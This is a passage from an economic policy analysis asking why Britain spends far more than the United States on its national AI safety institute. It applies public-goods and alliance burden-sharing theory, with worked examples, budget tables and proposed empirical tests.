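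### Benefits that stay with the payer

At least five states pay at the same time, which the pure model almost rules out. Joint products are a simple explanation, because a state that funds an AI safety body also gets benefits that no other state's spending can give it.

Todd Sandler and his co-authors built this possibility into the economics of alliances, and a small change to the earlier example shows how it works. Two members had incomes of 100 and 50 and put a weight of 0.4 on the public good. The larger paid 40 and the smaller paid nothing. If 0.1 of the weight on everything else moves to a private benefit that depends only on a member's own contribution, the larger member pays about 44.7 and the smaller about 14.1. The smaller member still gets the public good almost free, but it now contributes because it can get the private benefit, in this case its own expertise, only by paying for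 it.

Early access and expertise are clearly such benefits for Britain, and influence may be another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that middle powers acting alone can't write binding treaties to constrain the leading AI companies, but can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. A country in that position may get more influence from a good testing institute than from another diplomatic initiative.

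Findings that circulate only among allies give a state another reason to fund its own testing. Blomquist and colleagues call something a club good if outsiders can be kept from using it but members can share it without using it up. A government with its own testers has something to trade for access to other governments' results.

Japan's reasons for paying are even more openly national, and British tests can't provide the benefits it wants. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) presents "Trustworthy AI" as the country's competitive edge and calls its AI strategy both "risk management investment" and "growth investment". JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains that the government wants people to adopt AI and uses its safety institute, J-AISI, to build their trust. J-AISI's report on its work up to early 2026 describes a study of how to certify AI systems,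 whose goal was to find a "winning scenario for Japan".

But the United States gets private benefits too. In the worked example, the larger member still pays a larger share of its income, 45% against 28%. If countries cared only about the private benefits, and valued them equally, each would spend the same share of GDP. Joint products therefore explain why Britain pays something, but not why it pays 66 times as much relative to GDP as the United States. They could explain that gap only if each dollar brought Britain far more benefit than it brought the United States.

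That could be partly true, since the biggest developers are American and already have strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. Britain has to offer them something, such as free testing by very good people. But nobody has estimated the value of early access in either country, and without an estimate, private benefits can be made to fit any pattern of spending, just as the weights can.

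Private benefits also don't change who carries the burden. In *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, Hildebrandt (1990) proposed counting only the part of a member's contribution that spills over to other members, then dividing it by the member's national income plus the spillovers it receives. For AI safety bodies, the spillovers received are far too small relative to national income to affect the result. Even if all of CAISI's spending helped other countries, Britain would still carry a heavier burden than the United States as long as more than 1.5% of UK AISI's spending did. The share is almost certainly higher than that, given the tools UK AISI gives away and the flaws that developers fix after its tests.

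### When one good tester is enough

The standard model adds up everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods that work differently. The level of a weakest-link good, such as the protection from a chain of flood defences, depends on the smallest contribution, while the level of a best-shot good depends on the largest. He showed that, compared with the standard case, groups come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good and fall further short with a best-shot good.

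Part of safety testing looks like a best-shot good. If UK AISI finds a way round a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, a second institute that finds the same flaw a month later adds nothing. AI Impacts (2016) applied a similar classification by the economist Scott Barrett to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It grouped the technical problems of making such a system safe with asteroid deflection, as jobs that one country may find worth doing alone. It put restraint between rival governments in a separate class of goods that are much harder to provide. The article assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, so its conclusions apply less directly to models built by companies.

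Under the best-shot rule, the United States may be the free rider. To improve on Britain's work, it would have to fund a better institute than UK AISI from scratch, because the British £66m would no longer count towards the total. With the same preferences as before, spending a share a of income lowers a country's utility by about a. Raising the supply from the British level to the level Americans would choose increases their utility by a·log(ratio), where the ratio is America's a·w divided by Britain's. The gain exceeds the loss only if the logarithm is above 1, which requires a ratio above about 2.72.

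Britain can therefore be the only payer if its weight is at least 7.5/2.72, or about 2.8, times America's, which is much easier to believe than 7.5 times. If spending more on testing than UK AISI does would achieve little, Britain might not need a higher weight at all. Either country could then end up paying, perhaps depending on which started first.

Experiments suggest that people do leave such goods to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), participants contributed one after another under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

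The United States is also well placed to rely on Britain because, according to Transformer, CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding to share research and testing. But "free rider" may be too strong a term for a country that pays $10m, and alliance scholars have never agreed on what it covers. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) found its meaning "very much in doubt" more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO. "Cheap rider", the term in that paper's title, seems to describe the United States better.

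The best-shot explanation doesn't easily explain why the smaller institutes spend money. If only the best effort counts, CAISI and the Japanese and Singaporean institutes are wasting their money unless they are buying private benefits or work that UK AISI doesn't do. They are probably buying some of each. J-AISI reports that one of the international network's joint exercises examined how to evaluate models across languages. A British tester who doesn't speak Japanese can't replace one who does, however large the British budget is.

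Different testers also find different flaws in the same model. If two institutes each have an independent 60% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. The second institute therefore adds less than the first but is still worth having. In that case testing falls between a best-shot good and the standard sum, and the United States would gain from paying more.

The order of events doesn't fit well either. In a best-shot game, the player who moves first can do best by paying nothing, because the next player will then find it worthwhile to pay. Britain moved first and paid £100m, whereas a government mainly trying to let others pay would have waited for the United States to act.

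In theory, each country could specialise and pay for what it does best, with Britain testing models and the United States writing standards. Olson and Zeckhauser thought NATO members would gain from a similar division of labour, but that politics usually prevented it because each member paid for its own forces and so decided what they would be. National AI safety bodies face the same obstacle.

### Do American companies fill the gap?

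Government budgets leave out the safety work that AI companies pay for themselves, most of which is probably American. There is no reliable total for this spending. For the United States to match Britain's spending relative to GDP, it would need about $650m a year on top of CAISI's budget, or 0.23% of the $285.9bn of private investment that American AI companies received in 2025. If companies spend that much on testing models and studying their risks, which seems likely, the United States as a country is not an especially low spender.

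British spending could seem to contradict the prediction only because governments are the wrong unit to compare. Olson and Zeckhauser compared governments because governments pay for almost all defence. In AI, the companies that create the risk also pay for some of the protection, and they are concentrated in one country.

Company spending doesn't explain why the American government spends so little. If a company makes its AI model safer, British users benefit as well as American ones, so the Olson–Zeckhauser model implies that public spending should fall in both countries. A substitute for public spending can explain the gap between the two governments only if it is available to the American government but not the British one.

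Companies are also a poor substitute for some public work. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company will do too little safety work because it bears the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others. They add that some safety work also makes AI more capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund it. Public money is most needed for safety work that lacks this commercial benefit.

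*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that companies will fund too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come up front and many of the benefits go to people who didn't pay. It therefore calls public grants "essential", though it also suggests compulsory insurance, under which insurers or AI companies could end up funding safety research jointly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* adds that developers may keep their safety research secret because publishing it could reveal how their models work. Above all, a company that tests its own model has an interest in the model passing, so its results can't replace an independent check.

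The US government has easier access to AI companies than the British government does. It can call in their executives and restrict their exports. Transformer reported that after Anthropic developed Mythos, CAISI's director held technical meetings with the company and administration officials, and that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national cyber director took part in the wider discussions. A government that can get information this way may see less need for a large testing institute.

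In their 1966 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser noted that the country that values defence less in total can still end up paying for all of it, if each additional unit is worth more to that country. Americans may have more at stake in AI safety overall, but one more test is worth more to the British government because it starts with less information.

The record since 2023 gives this idea little support. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a 2023 presidential order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the US government, and that oversight ended after the change of administration. If such information were a substitute for testing, losing it should have made a larger CAISI more attractive, but Congress kept the budget at $10m. The administration asked for $27m for fiscal 2027, but presented this as money for testing and research, not as a replacement for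 the lost reports.

Some Americans who follow CAISI closely don't think the government already has what it needs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States would benefit from being able to do the kind of work UK AISI does. Access to executives also isn't enough to know whether a model is safe, because somebody still has to check what a chief executive tells the Treasury secretary.

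### Did any state respond to another?

In the pure model, when a good is this cheap relative to income, a contributor cuts its spending by almost a dollar for each dollar that others add. Japan raised its spending from about $2.5m to as much as $47m a year, so the other contributors together should have cut up to about $44m. Only Britain had a large enough budget to make most of that cut, which would have taken up to half of UK AISI's money, but Britain added £120m.

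| Change | When | Reason | Does it look like free riding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain plans to cut UK AISI from £66m to £60m a year | 2025 | None given | No, Japan's increase came later |
| Japan gives its institute up to ¥8.8bn | From December 2025 | To catch up with UK AISI | No, Japan raised its spending because Britain's was high |
| The US administration requests $27m for CAISI | 2026 | More testing and research | No, it wanted to spend more |
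| Congress leaves CAISI at $10m | 2026 | Delays to the whole budget | No sign of it |
| Britain adds £120m for UK AISI | October 2026 | Probably security incidents | No, it followed Japan's increase |

None of these changes looks like a state cutting its spending because another was paying. Japan did the reverse, taking UK AISI's size as its target. Its government wanted to dispel the public's concerns about AI, according to a draft plan described in Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. This looks more like a government trying not to fall behind than one relying on others to pay.

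British spending plays a similar role in the American debate. Transformer compared CAISI unfavourably with UK AISI in an article on how to strengthen CAISI. The Olson–Zeckhauser model doesn't account for this, because it treats another country's spending only as a reason to spend less, while in politics people can also use it to embarrass their own government.

HM Treasury didn't justify the extra £120m by pointing to other countries' budgets.

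These changes don't rule out free riding, because AI became more worrying for everyone at the same time. If the incidents of 2026 made every government care more about safety, each could have spent more than before but still less than it would have if the others had spent nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser's exception for all-out war works in a similar way. Detecting free riding would require knowing what Britain would have spent if Japan had done nothing, which nobody knows.

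The sums may also be too small for this kind of calculation. UK AISI costs about £1 a year per person in Britain, and CAISI costs about 3 cents per American. Finance ministries do not usually estimate the marginal benefit of something that cheap, let alone adjust their spending on it in response to a foreign budget. To get funded, it needs someone senior who cares about it and a bill or spending review that can include it.

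Sunak cared about AI safety, and his taskforce got £100m in 2023, so UK AISI started from a high level of funding. CAISI began in a standards agency and has depended on a Congress that often fails to pass its budgets on time. Its supporters then faced a House spending ceiling of $20m that was unrelated to British testing. Bullock told Transformer that such changes tend to come in short bursts after long quiet periods, perhaps when "some scary thing happens". Britain's 2026 increase fits that pattern well, and a future American increase may too.

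Timing can explain why an increase came in October rather than March, but the gap has lasted through changes of government in both countries, so it probably has a steadier cause. CAISI's budget was $10m in three successive years, under Joe Biden and then Donald Trump, and Britain kept its lead under both Conservative and Labour governments.

Inertia could be that cause. Most governments base each budget on the previous year's, so a large difference in 2023 could persist for years without anyone defending it. Inertia also explains why Japan's spending could jump as soon as the prime minister took an interest. It seems to explain the basic gap better than careful calculation by either government, though early access and influence may well have helped UK AISI keep its funding.

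### What would tell the explanations apart?

These explanations can overlap, but they predict different things that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What to look at | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain values safety more | What people in both countries say they would pay to reduce the same risk | A much higher British figure relative to income |
| Private benefits | How UK AISI divides its money between published and restricted work | Most of the money going to access, advice and secret findings |
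| One good tester is enough | Flaws found when two institutes test the same model separately | Almost complete overlap |
| Washington has other sources | What US officials learn from companies and intelligence agencies | More money for CAISI after those sources shrink |
| Politics and inertia | Budgets in years without elections or major incidents | Little change, whatever other countries do |

The overlap between testers is probably the easiest to measure. UK AISI and CAISI already test some of the same models, so they could compare their lists of flaws without publishing them. If CAISI rarely found flaws that UK AISI had missed, Americans would have a reasonable case for relying on Britain, but frequent new findings would make the small American budget harder to justify.

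A large increase for CAISI would be the most direct test of free riding. If Congress gave it the $27m that the administration requested, the pure model predicts that Britain would cut UK AISI by almost $17m. If Congress gave it $100m, the predicted cut would be almost $90m, enough to close UK AISI. Britain could make either cut in the spending review it has promised for 2027. The cut would be much smaller if joint products explain British spending, and there would be none if politics and inertia explain it.

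If Congress raised spending after another major AI incident, Britain would probably be spending more for the same reason, and nobody could separate the incident's effect on British spending from the effect of the American increase. An American increase caused by something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the House's spending ceiling, would be much more informative.
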